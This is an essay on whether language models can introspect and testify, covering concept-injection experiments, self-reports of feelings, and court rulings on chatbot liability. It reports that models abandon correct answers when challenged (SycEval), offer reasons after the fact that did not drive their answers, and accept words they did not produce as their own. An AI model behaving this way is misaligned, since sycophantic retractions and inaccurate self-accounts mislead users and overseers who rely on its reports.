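Binder and colleagues suggest an explanation, *self-simulation*, that is close to Evans's observation. If a model is asked for the second letter of the animal it would name next in a list, it may work out which animal comes next and then pick out the letter, without printing the animal first. It would then be answering a question about itself by working out something about animals. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model access that outsiders lack, but deny that the model would thereby represent its own states.

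The ability was also narrow. The models did badly at predicting properties of long answers, such as stories, and training them on simple predictions didn't make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for privileged access in another area, models' knowledge of language, and did not find it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which shares an author with that study, describes the result as a challenge to the scope of the earlier claims, but notes that the models were fairly small.

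Plunkett and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in 2025. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team trained models to choose between options by giving randomly generated weights to their features. The models could then state those weights accurately, though they could not have inferred them from general knowledge about people or AI. Plunkett and colleagues warn that the models may have stored this knowledge about themselves during training, rather than observing their choices as they made them. Stored knowledge would be enough for a user who wants to know what a model's advice depends on, as long as it stayed up to date.

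### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wanted a test in which researchers know what is going on inside the model because they have put it there. He counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- the description is accurate,
- it would have been different if the state had been different,
- the state influences the description from inside the network, and not through words the model has already produced, and
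- the model has in some way registered the state before describing it, and isn't merely giving in to an impulse to say a word.

The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets it.

To find the pattern of activity for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after similar requests about other things. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the full wording, in which the researcher says that a thought will be injected on half of the trials. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activity while it read the question and replied.

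Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the experimenter added patterns representing concepts at the most effective strength, about two thirds of the way through the network. To succeed, it had to report a thought and identify the concept before mentioning the word in any other way. None of Anthropic's released models reported a thought in 100 trials in which the experimenter hadn't added one. A general tendency to say yes doesn't explain Opus 4.1's reports, because the added patterns didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no.

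Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey added the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. At high strengths, the model sometimes ignored the question and talked as if it were a person, remarking in one case that fruits and vegetables were good for it. It also did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that version, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

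Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether a model can know that it meant what it said. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, as if Opus 4.1 had produced it, and the model afterwards called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended and explained why it had said it. The model therefore seems to have consulted its earlier activity, as well as the text, in deciding whether the word was its own. This ability is relevant to the assurance view, which requires speakers to know what they are doing with their words. But the model also accepted responsibility for a word that somebody else had chosen, which suggests that the ability can easily mislead.

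Other researchers have reproduced the main effect, though their results make it look less like self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald tested two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4% to 32%, depending on where in the network the researchers added the pattern. Neither model reported one in the few dozen trials without an injection. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, and the best rate at any layer was about 14%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple".

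If the models could dimly observe the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it, such as "cake" for "bread." The wrong guesses don't, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect *that* something is unusual but not *what* it is. They think a model gets the concept right only because the added pattern makes it more likely to talk about that concept. When they made the model say the concept word before the question, it became much better at naming the concept but only a little better at detecting an injection, which also suggests that detection and naming are separate processes.

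Lederman and Mahowald's controls raise a further doubt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even where this problem was small, Qwen could be induced to make strange claims. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think that Qwen detects something, because at the same layers it reported an injected thought more often than it made any of these claims.

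Singh and colleagues question what Lindsey's experiment detects. In some trials they left the network unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often described this as an injected thought too. When Singh and colleagues offered "somebody has manipulated the text" as a third possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Both results would be expected if the models respond to anything irregular, whether in the prompt or inside the network. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's own models this way, and they expect that developers could train a model to tell the two apart. But the training might teach the model only that one task, not a general ability.

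They make a similar criticism of an experiment that concerns belief more directly. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a text that contradicted something the models knew, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France, then measured how strongly the network represented each answer and asked the model to predict the result. Llama 3 70B put the measurements in the correct one of three groups about half the time, which is better than chance. But a simple classifier did at least as well when given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing about the conflict or the network's response to it, so the model could have been guessing from the names too.

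Models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald found that in trials where a model denied that a concept had been injected, its middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as in trials without an injection, and later layers had suppressed this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes signs of the same ability in an open model with 32 billion parameters, even when the researchers had added the concept only to an earlier part of the conversation. A model's "no" about its own state is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

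### What a model can put into words

Anthropic's researchers then asked which parts of a network's activity can affect what a model says about itself. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured how small changes in the activity at each layer affect the chance that a model will produce a given word, either immediately or later on. Averaging these measurements over a thousand texts gave them a pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary. Roughly speaking, when the pattern for "soccer" is active, the model is in a position to talk about soccer, whether or not it does. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

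A small part of a language model's internal activity matters far more for its reports than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to say "Soccer", but when they replaced its internal pattern for the word "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it said "Rugby". They then split the full pattern of activity for each concept into the part that such word patterns could reproduce, about 6% or 7% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping only the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

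The same patterns are involved in reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. If researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" inside the network, it answers 6, although neither animal is named in the question or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as expected 70% of the time. These patterns probably matter more to the accuracy of belief reports than the injected thoughts do, because when a model says that it had a spider in mind, the same activity may have produced both that statement and its answer.

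But much of what a model does doesn't involve these word patterns. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it was using the length, but no number appeared among the active word patterns. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly, saying 46 in one case. They then changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties within the word patterns. The model now said 65, but when it was continuing the passage, its line breaks stayed where they were.

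What a model reports can therefore differ from what guides its behaviour, even when both concern the same fact. Similarly, the pharmacist might be good at predicting which patients will forget their pills without being able to say what she bases her predictions on. If asked, she could form an opinion about this on the spot, which might be right but wouldn't have guided her predictions.

The results also suggest that a wrong guess may correctly report something in the network that nobody injected. When Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by claiming that it had detected an injected thought, its most likely guess was "elephant". The pattern for "elephant" had been active while the model read the question, so the guess may have been a report of that pattern. It is unknown whether the same is true of Qwen's "apple" guesses.

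Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only concepts with a short name in the model's vocabulary, and that it treats them as an unordered collection. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combines those concepts. The method also can't show whether the model believes something, since the pattern for rugby is active whether the model thinks rugby is dangerous or only thinks that other people believe it is.

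### Claims to have feelings

In all these experiments, researchers could check the model's report by running the prompt or looking up the concept they had added. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model enjoys a conversation, because researchers don't agree on what in a network would make such a claim true. Some of the models in Lindsey's experiments described emotional reactions to the added concepts, and he says that nothing in the experiments supports those descriptions.

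Gurnee and colleagues came closest to examining what produces a model's claims about its own experience. They asked three Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness and found that patterns for words like "thinking" and "feeling" were active much of the time. When they suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each point, in a limited range of layers, the models still wrote fluently about their own processing but in far more mechanical language. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had hardly any effect. The change was just as marked when the models described how a person felt on opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years. The patterns therefore seem to be needed for writing about anyone's experience, and the result doesn't show that they were experiences the models had been reporting.

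In pretraining, a language model processes countless sentences in which people say they are bored, in pain or delighted to help, so it could produce such sentences even if it felt nothing. Post-training then steers it toward answers its developers prefer, so whether the model claims feelings, denies them or says it is unsure, it may only be giving the answer it was trained to give. Post-training can also affect how models do on introspective exercises. In Lindsey's experiments, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in them, and versions with the same pretraining but different post-training did better.

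Suppose developers have trained a model to deny having feelings, and it does so in 98% of conversations if it has none and in 90% if it has some. A listener who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after hearing a denial, raise the probability that the model has no feelings from 0.5 to only about 0.52. If the model instead claims to have feelings, the probability that it has some rises to about 0.83, because the claim is five times as likely when it is true. If developers had trained the model to claim feelings, a denial would be the more informative answer.

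These figures are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones. We can find out how often a pharmacist says "They're safe" about dangerous medicines by looking up the medicines. To find out how often models without feelings claim to have them, we would need models that everyone agreed had none. The rare claim in the example might also come from a novel in the training text. In that case, the model would be no more likely to make the claim if it were true than if it were false, so the claim would not be evidence that it has feelings.

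Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way around this difficulty in 2023. Developers would train a model to answer many questions about itself whose answers they can check, such as how it would behave in some situation, while trying not to teach it stock answers about consciousness. If the model acquired a general ability to report its own states, they could ask it about states they can't check. Lederman and Mahowald credit Long with the argument that nothing about language models rules out introspection in principle.

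Perez and Long both helped write *Looking Inward*, and its results are partly encouraging for their proposal. Training improved the models' reports about themselves in a way that another model couldn't match. But the proposal depends on the ability extending to new kinds of question, and there the models did poorly. Even if later models do better, they may succeed on checkable questions through processes that don't apply to feelings. A model can work out the second letter of its answer by working out the answer, but it has no similar way to work out whether it is unhappy. If it began to give steady, confident answers about its feelings after such training, we still wouldn't know whether it had learned to observe something or only what tone to use when answering questions about itself.

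### Petruzella's charge of inconsistency

Petruzella thinks that people are inconsistent about such claims whether or not models have feelings. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. On most subjects, people treat what an AI system says as testimony.
2. In doing so, they commit themselves to judging its statements on grounds that bear on their truth.
3. When the system says that it finds a problem interesting, or that there is something it is like to work on it, they dismiss the statement without evaluating it.
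4. They do so because of its subject, and not because of anything about the particular statement.
5. So the dismissal looks more like a convenient exemption than like caution.

Petruzella asks why training on human text should discredit what models say about their feelings if it doesn't discredit what they say about history, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, which they also learned from human text. He suspects that people treat the two differently out of convenience, because taking a model's claims about its feelings seriously might create obligations towards it. He compares this to what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because it may not be possible to wrong a model. He asks people to evaluate models' claims about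 their feelings as they would other claims, not necessarily to believe them.

Petruzella also criticises people who treat a model's "I have no feelings" as confirmation that it has none but dismiss "I have feelings" as a product of training, even though training affects both statements. He adds that even a sincere denial can be false. People with depersonalization disorder sometimes report that they are like automatons with no real inner life, although they still have experiences.

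The best reply to the charge starts from an objection that Petruzella discusses. When a model repeats the date of the Battle of Hastings, the evidence that people had when they wrote about the battle still supports the statement, because it is about the same event. People who wrote "I find this interesting" had evidence about themselves. When a model produces that sentence, "I" refers to something none of them had encountered, so their evidence doesn't support it, and it may be false even if it was true when they wrote it.

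Petruzella grants that this objection has force but answers that people's reports of their own feelings don't rest on a chain of evidence from other people either. We believe a man who says he is in pain because we assume he has access to his pain, and the dispute is over whether models have access to anything similar.

A child learns to say "it hurts" from adults who have just seen her fall and can hear her crying, so her use of the words is connected with her condition from the start. Other people are also built much like her, which gives them reason to think her words mean what theirs do. A language model, by contrast, learns the word "interesting" from text, and then from people who rank its answers without being able to tell whether it is interested. This gives us reason to doubt that its use of the word is connected with its condition. We would have the same doubt about a person who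 had learned to talk about pain entirely from novels and had never shown any sign of being hurt.

Petruzella answers the point about how people are built. We are more confident that mammals are conscious than that insects are, although both are animals, so we must be relying on more specific features, such as the complexity of their nervous systems and what they can do. Anyone who argues from similarity should therefore say which features would count in a machine. This demand is fair, and it can be partly met. A model's claims to be interested would deserve more credit if researchers found a state in the network that did some of what interest does in people, such as keeping the model on a problem, and if the claims came and went with that state rather than with the wording of the question. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the state was felt, but they could no longer say that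 the claims had no connection to anything in the model.

The reply also gives us reasons to take some self-reports more seriously than others. Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. "I believe that is dangerous" can be accurate because of what the model has learned about medicines, as Evans's observation suggests. Neither reason applies to "I'm enjoying this" or "I don't enjoy anything". So people who accept reports of confidence and belief but doubt "I'm enjoying this" aren't necessarily choosing the reports that suit them. But someone who quotes "I don't enjoy anything" as proof that a model has no feelings is open to Petruzella's charge.

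## Who answers for what a language model says

A patient who gets bad advice from a pharmacist can ask her why she gave it, argue with her, and expect her to take it back. He can remind her of it a month later, and he can complain to people with the power to penalise her. We call her answerable without asking which of these we mean, because all of them are usually possible with a person. Only some are possible with a language model, so we have to consider them separately.

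### Giving the reasons one had

If a model warns a user that two medicines are dangerous together and she asks why, it will normally give a mechanism, such as that both thin the blood. She can check this in a reference book, and it may be a good reason not to take them together, but it may not be why the model warned her. The model's account of its warning could be wrong in the same way as a model's account of its mental arithmetic was when Anthropic's researchers checked it. The model may have produced "dangerous" because the two names often appear near warnings in its training text, and come up with the pharmacological explanation only when she asked.

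People also make up reasons afterwards, and this weakens their answerability too, since on Hieronymi's account they answer for what they took to bear on the question. If the pharmacist warned the patient because of a trial and he shows her that the trial was faulty, she no longer has that ground for the warning. If she made up her reason afterwards, he can refute it without affecting whatever made her say "dangerous". A model's reasons may likewise help the user judge the medicines, but unless the warning depended on them, they don't show that the model can answer for it.

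### Remembering what one said

Within a single conversation, a model can usually refer to everything it has said, because the network works from the whole text so far. In a new conversation without memory, it has no access to its earlier statements. A user can paste in a warning from last month and ask the model to defend it, but the model has to rely on her word that it gave the warning.

Some chatbots now store notes on earlier conversations, or search the conversations themselves, and add what they find to the prompt. The model can then say, "Last month I told you not to combine these." A pharmacist who has forgotten a customer can likewise look up her notes, and she can still answer for her advice because the notes are hers and she can reconsider it. The model's notes, however, may come from an older network that the company has since replaced. The new model can correct the old advice,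 as a new pharmacist can correct her predecessor's, but it is connected to the old model only through the company.

Memory of this kind is also usually tied to one user's account. If a user convinces the model that its warning was mistaken, the correction may carry over to her next conversation but not reach the other people who received the same warning. By contrast, a pharmacist who discovers her mistake can stop repeating it that afternoon.

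Access to an earlier answer can also change how a model responds to criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models a question, gave them advice, and let them answer again. The researchers could hide the first answer from the model, which is impossible with a person who remembers it. Models that could see their first answer grew more confident in it and were less willing to change it. Models also gave opposing advice more weight, relative to supporting advice, than Bayes' theorem would justify.

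### What a retraction is worth

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change their answers when challenged. They asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematics and medical questions, then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The challenges ranged from a simple objection to one that cited a source.

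The models switched to the answer the challenge supported in 58.19% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. The second figure understates the problem because it is a share of all cases, including those that began with a wrong answer. At least 43.52% of cases began that way, so at most 56.48% began with a right answer. The models therefore gave up at least 26% of their right answers. Challenges that cited a source caused the most switches from right to wrong.

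These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Ying and colleagues give examples of sycophantic answers in which a Llama model behaves the same way.

Suppose our user objects to a warning without giving a reason, and that such warnings are wrong 20% of the time. The model retracts 90% of the wrong warnings. If it also retracts 2% of the correct ones, a retraction raises the probability that the warning was wrong from 0.2 to about 0.92, and she can reasonably rely on it. If it retracts 26% of the correct ones, the probability rises only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.208), or about 0.46. The original warning is then still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though the model has apologised and told her the medicines are safe. If the model retracts correct and incorrect warnings equally often, the probability stays at 0.2, and the retraction gives her no evidence about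 whether the warning was wrong.

Even a model that backs down too easily provides useful evidence when it keeps to its answer. At the 26% rate, the probability that the warning was wrong falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 if the model repeats it after the user objects. The 26% is an average over many kinds of challenge and the other figures are invented, but they show why "you're right, I was mistaken" is poor evidence of a mistake. The user would do better to ask again in a new conversation, without revealing which answer she prefers.

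A person who retracts a claim also does more than provide evidence. She admits that she misled someone and may owe him something for it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, because it lacks capacities that apologising requires and isn't the kind of moral agent that can do what apologies do. Even if they are right, a chatbot's correction can still be valuable, because a speaker who withdraws a false claim in response to good evidence has done part of what we ask of her, whether or not she is sorry.

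A model seems least able to supply the remaining part, which is suffering a loss when it is wrong. This matters for both Butlin and Viebahn's sanction requirement and the staking view. If no current model has interests that an error could damage, any loss has to fall on somebody else.

### Nickel's division of authorship

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), the philosopher Philip Nickel considers who might answer for what a machine says, using programs that write driving directions as his main example. Google Maps can describe a route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one has ever thought about. The designer of a thermometer knows what it will show at any given temperature, but no engineer at Google could have said in advance what step 110 of that route would be. Nickel concludes that the program is, to a substantial degree, the author of the directions.

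But authorship of this kind covers only the *content* of a speech act, what someone says. A speech act also has a *force*, what someone does in saying it, such as asserting, asking or promising. A machine can produce sentences that look like assertions or promises, but Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for them. The force must therefore come from a person or company, or from nobody.

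Nickel's example of the first arrangement is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the brand and exact price to her because he doesn't know them. Lisa chooses her own words in the shop, but she speaks for Bart, and he is the one who has to answer if anyone asks why they bought that flour. Nickel calls this proxy speech. Butlin and Viebahn also recognise that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. The clearest case would be someone who has a model draft a letter, reads it, and sends it under her own name.

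The proposal explains whom the user has a complaint against in the example of the company that secretly tells its model to call every combination of medicines dangerous. Nickel describes a navigation system that is supposed to give the fastest route, but whose engineers have taken money from a coffee retailer to route drivers past its shops. Nickel counts the system's directions as insincere, whatever goes on inside the machine, because somebody deliberately designed it not to give the fastest route. By the same reasoning, the blanket warning about medicines is insincere and the user's complaint is against the company.

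### A statement nobody foresaw

An answer that nobody designed is a harder case. Suppose the model tells our user that her two medicines are safe to take together, but nobody at the company has ever considered them, and the company's medical adviser would have said they aren't.

On the direct-expression view, the company can't be testifying to the model's answer, because it has no corresponding belief to express. The assurance view seems more promising, since people can vouch for statements they haven't seen. The publisher of a drug handbook, for example, vouches for thousands of entries that its directors will never read. But the directors are vouching for the work of the pharmacists who wrote those entries, and no one like them wrote the model's answer.

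The company could instead test the model on thousands of drug combinations and then tell the public to rely on it for such questions. That would be a real assurance from people who had grounds for it, but they would be vouching for the model's reliability. The user would have the company's testimony that the model is usually right about medicines. She would infer from this that it is probably right about hers, but its answer would still be only evidence about them.

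Developers rarely go even that far for a general-purpose chatbot. Lisa's errand is narrow, and if she told the shopkeeper that her father had sold his house, the shopkeeper could hardly hold Bart to it. Similarly, an airline's chatbot is there to answer questions about the airline. A general assistant will discuss almost anything, so it is hard to say which of its statements fall within the task the company gave it.

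*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises another objection to the proxy proposal. Proposals like Nickel's make the owner responsible in the chatbot's place, but speakers owe the commitments they take on to the people they are talking with, and the missing responsibility is of this interpersonal kind. The objection seems right about an ordinary exchange. When our user asks "Why?", she is asking whoever told her. In his work on assurance, Nickel allows that a speaker who relied on somebody else's testimony can refer a challenge back to that person, so she might try the company. Its staff could refund her subscription, which the model couldn't do, and explain how they trained the model and what it scored on a medical test. But they probably couldn't explain why it thought these two medicines were safe.

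### Moffatt and Walters

Two well-known rulings deal with false statements that nobody at the company intended. In the first, the company's staff knew the statement was wrong.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot's reply said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

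In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading statement as negligent misrepresentation by the airline. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

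In the second case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. Its answer falsely connected Mark Walters, a radio host, with embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output to state actual facts, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages.

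The first ground bears most directly on testimony. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports that the judge also relied on warnings in the conversation itself. According to her order, as AEI quotes it, Riehl had read in ChatGPT's replies that it could not open his link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he had established that it had done so again.

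Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. As the law professor Eric Goldman reports, the judge answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistaken output, no matter how careful it was. The legal test was whether OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, and Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently.

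The two rulings don't conflict. Moffatt believed the airline's chatbot and spent money because of it, whereas Riehl didn't believe ChatGPT, and the person who sued was somebody else, whose reputation had not suffered. The airline's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own rules, while ChatGPT was summarising a document it couldn't open. The Moffatt decision doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong.

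Warnings work a little like a speaker's refusal to give her word. If she says "I'm only guessing, so look it up," it is harder to complain when the guess is wrong. But a general warning on a website is not much like a hedge on a particular claim, because it accompanies true and false answers alike. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if such warnings were always enough. Tedone expects them to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. Our user may not see a warning at all. Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* quotes research that found one in fewer than 1% of 2025 models' answers to medical questions.

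### Rulings in 2026

German courts have since gone further than the Canadian tribunal. Aesthetify runs a cosmetic practice for two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, and its chatbot wrongly described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims. The law firm MME (2026) reports that the judges refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and held that the company would be liable even if the programming was correct and the training data accurate. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. It also describes a 2025 California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

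On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the judges called the claims Google's "own statements" and rejected the argument that readers could check the links. But they also limited the summaries' free-speech protection because they considered such content "the result of an algorithm" that doesn't express anyone's personal conviction, as Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode’s incorrect* reports. They therefore attributed the statement to Google even though nobody at Google was convinced of it. Their practical reason was that the linked websites had never made the false claims, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue if Google wasn't liable.

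In a later case, the political activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. As a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His evidence includes the tools' output about themselves. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

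Google replied that these admissions are unreliable because most of Starbuck's complaint alleges that the AI constantly says false things about him. Starbuck could answer that a source can be wrong about one subject and right about another, but a model has no obvious access to what it told millions of other people unless somebody has given it the records. On 24 July 2026, the judge allowed the case to proceed under a lenient standard that required her to assume his allegations were true, so she has not found that the admissions are reliable. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she thought it premature to discount the alleged bias. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls the idea of proving malice from the chatbot's statements "sensational". If a jury accepts that idea, it will be using a model's self-report as evidence about the company, and perhaps as the best evidence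 in the case.

### Liability without testimony

A court can make a company pay for a false statement without deciding that anyone testified. The maker of a faulty thermometer may have to compensate a patient who trusted it, though nobody thinks the thermometer or its maker told him his temperature. A friend who lies to you about where she spent the weekend has given you false testimony, but she usually owes you nothing in law.

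The judges also didn't look for what the theories of testimony require. In Hamm and Munich, they held companies responsible without finding that the companies believed the software's output. In Georgia, the judge asked what OpenAI had done to prevent errors, and actual malice concerns the defendant's state of mind, so nobody has had to decide whether ChatGPT believed that Walters was an embezzler.

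Nickel holds that legal and institutional norms partly settle when a computer speaks and on whose behalf. This reply is convincing for promises and contracts. In 2013 he imagined a company refusing to honour tickets its system had sold too cheaply, on the ground that the prices did not reflect its intentions. If the law binds the company to those prices, the company has in effect sold the tickets at them, because a sale is partly a legal act. Moffatt's case was similar, because the statement was about the airline's own refunds and the airline could have made it true by paying one.

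If a company accepts responsibility for the statement that two medicines are safe, that doesn't make them safe. A court can decide who pays if the user falls ill, but its decision doesn't give her a reason to believe the statement. Liability might give her a reason indirectly, since speakers who expect to answer for their mistakes tend to take more care. A company facing lawsuits may likewise test its model more thoroughly, and a user who knows this has better evidence that what the model says is true.

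The company can also protect itself by adding warnings, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, or by having the model avoid the subject. After the complaint about Dr Rick and Dr Nick, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, Aesthetify changed its chatbot to answer questions about their specialist status neutrally. This stopped the chatbot from repeating the false claim, but patients who wanted to know whether the doctors were specialists now had to ask someone else.
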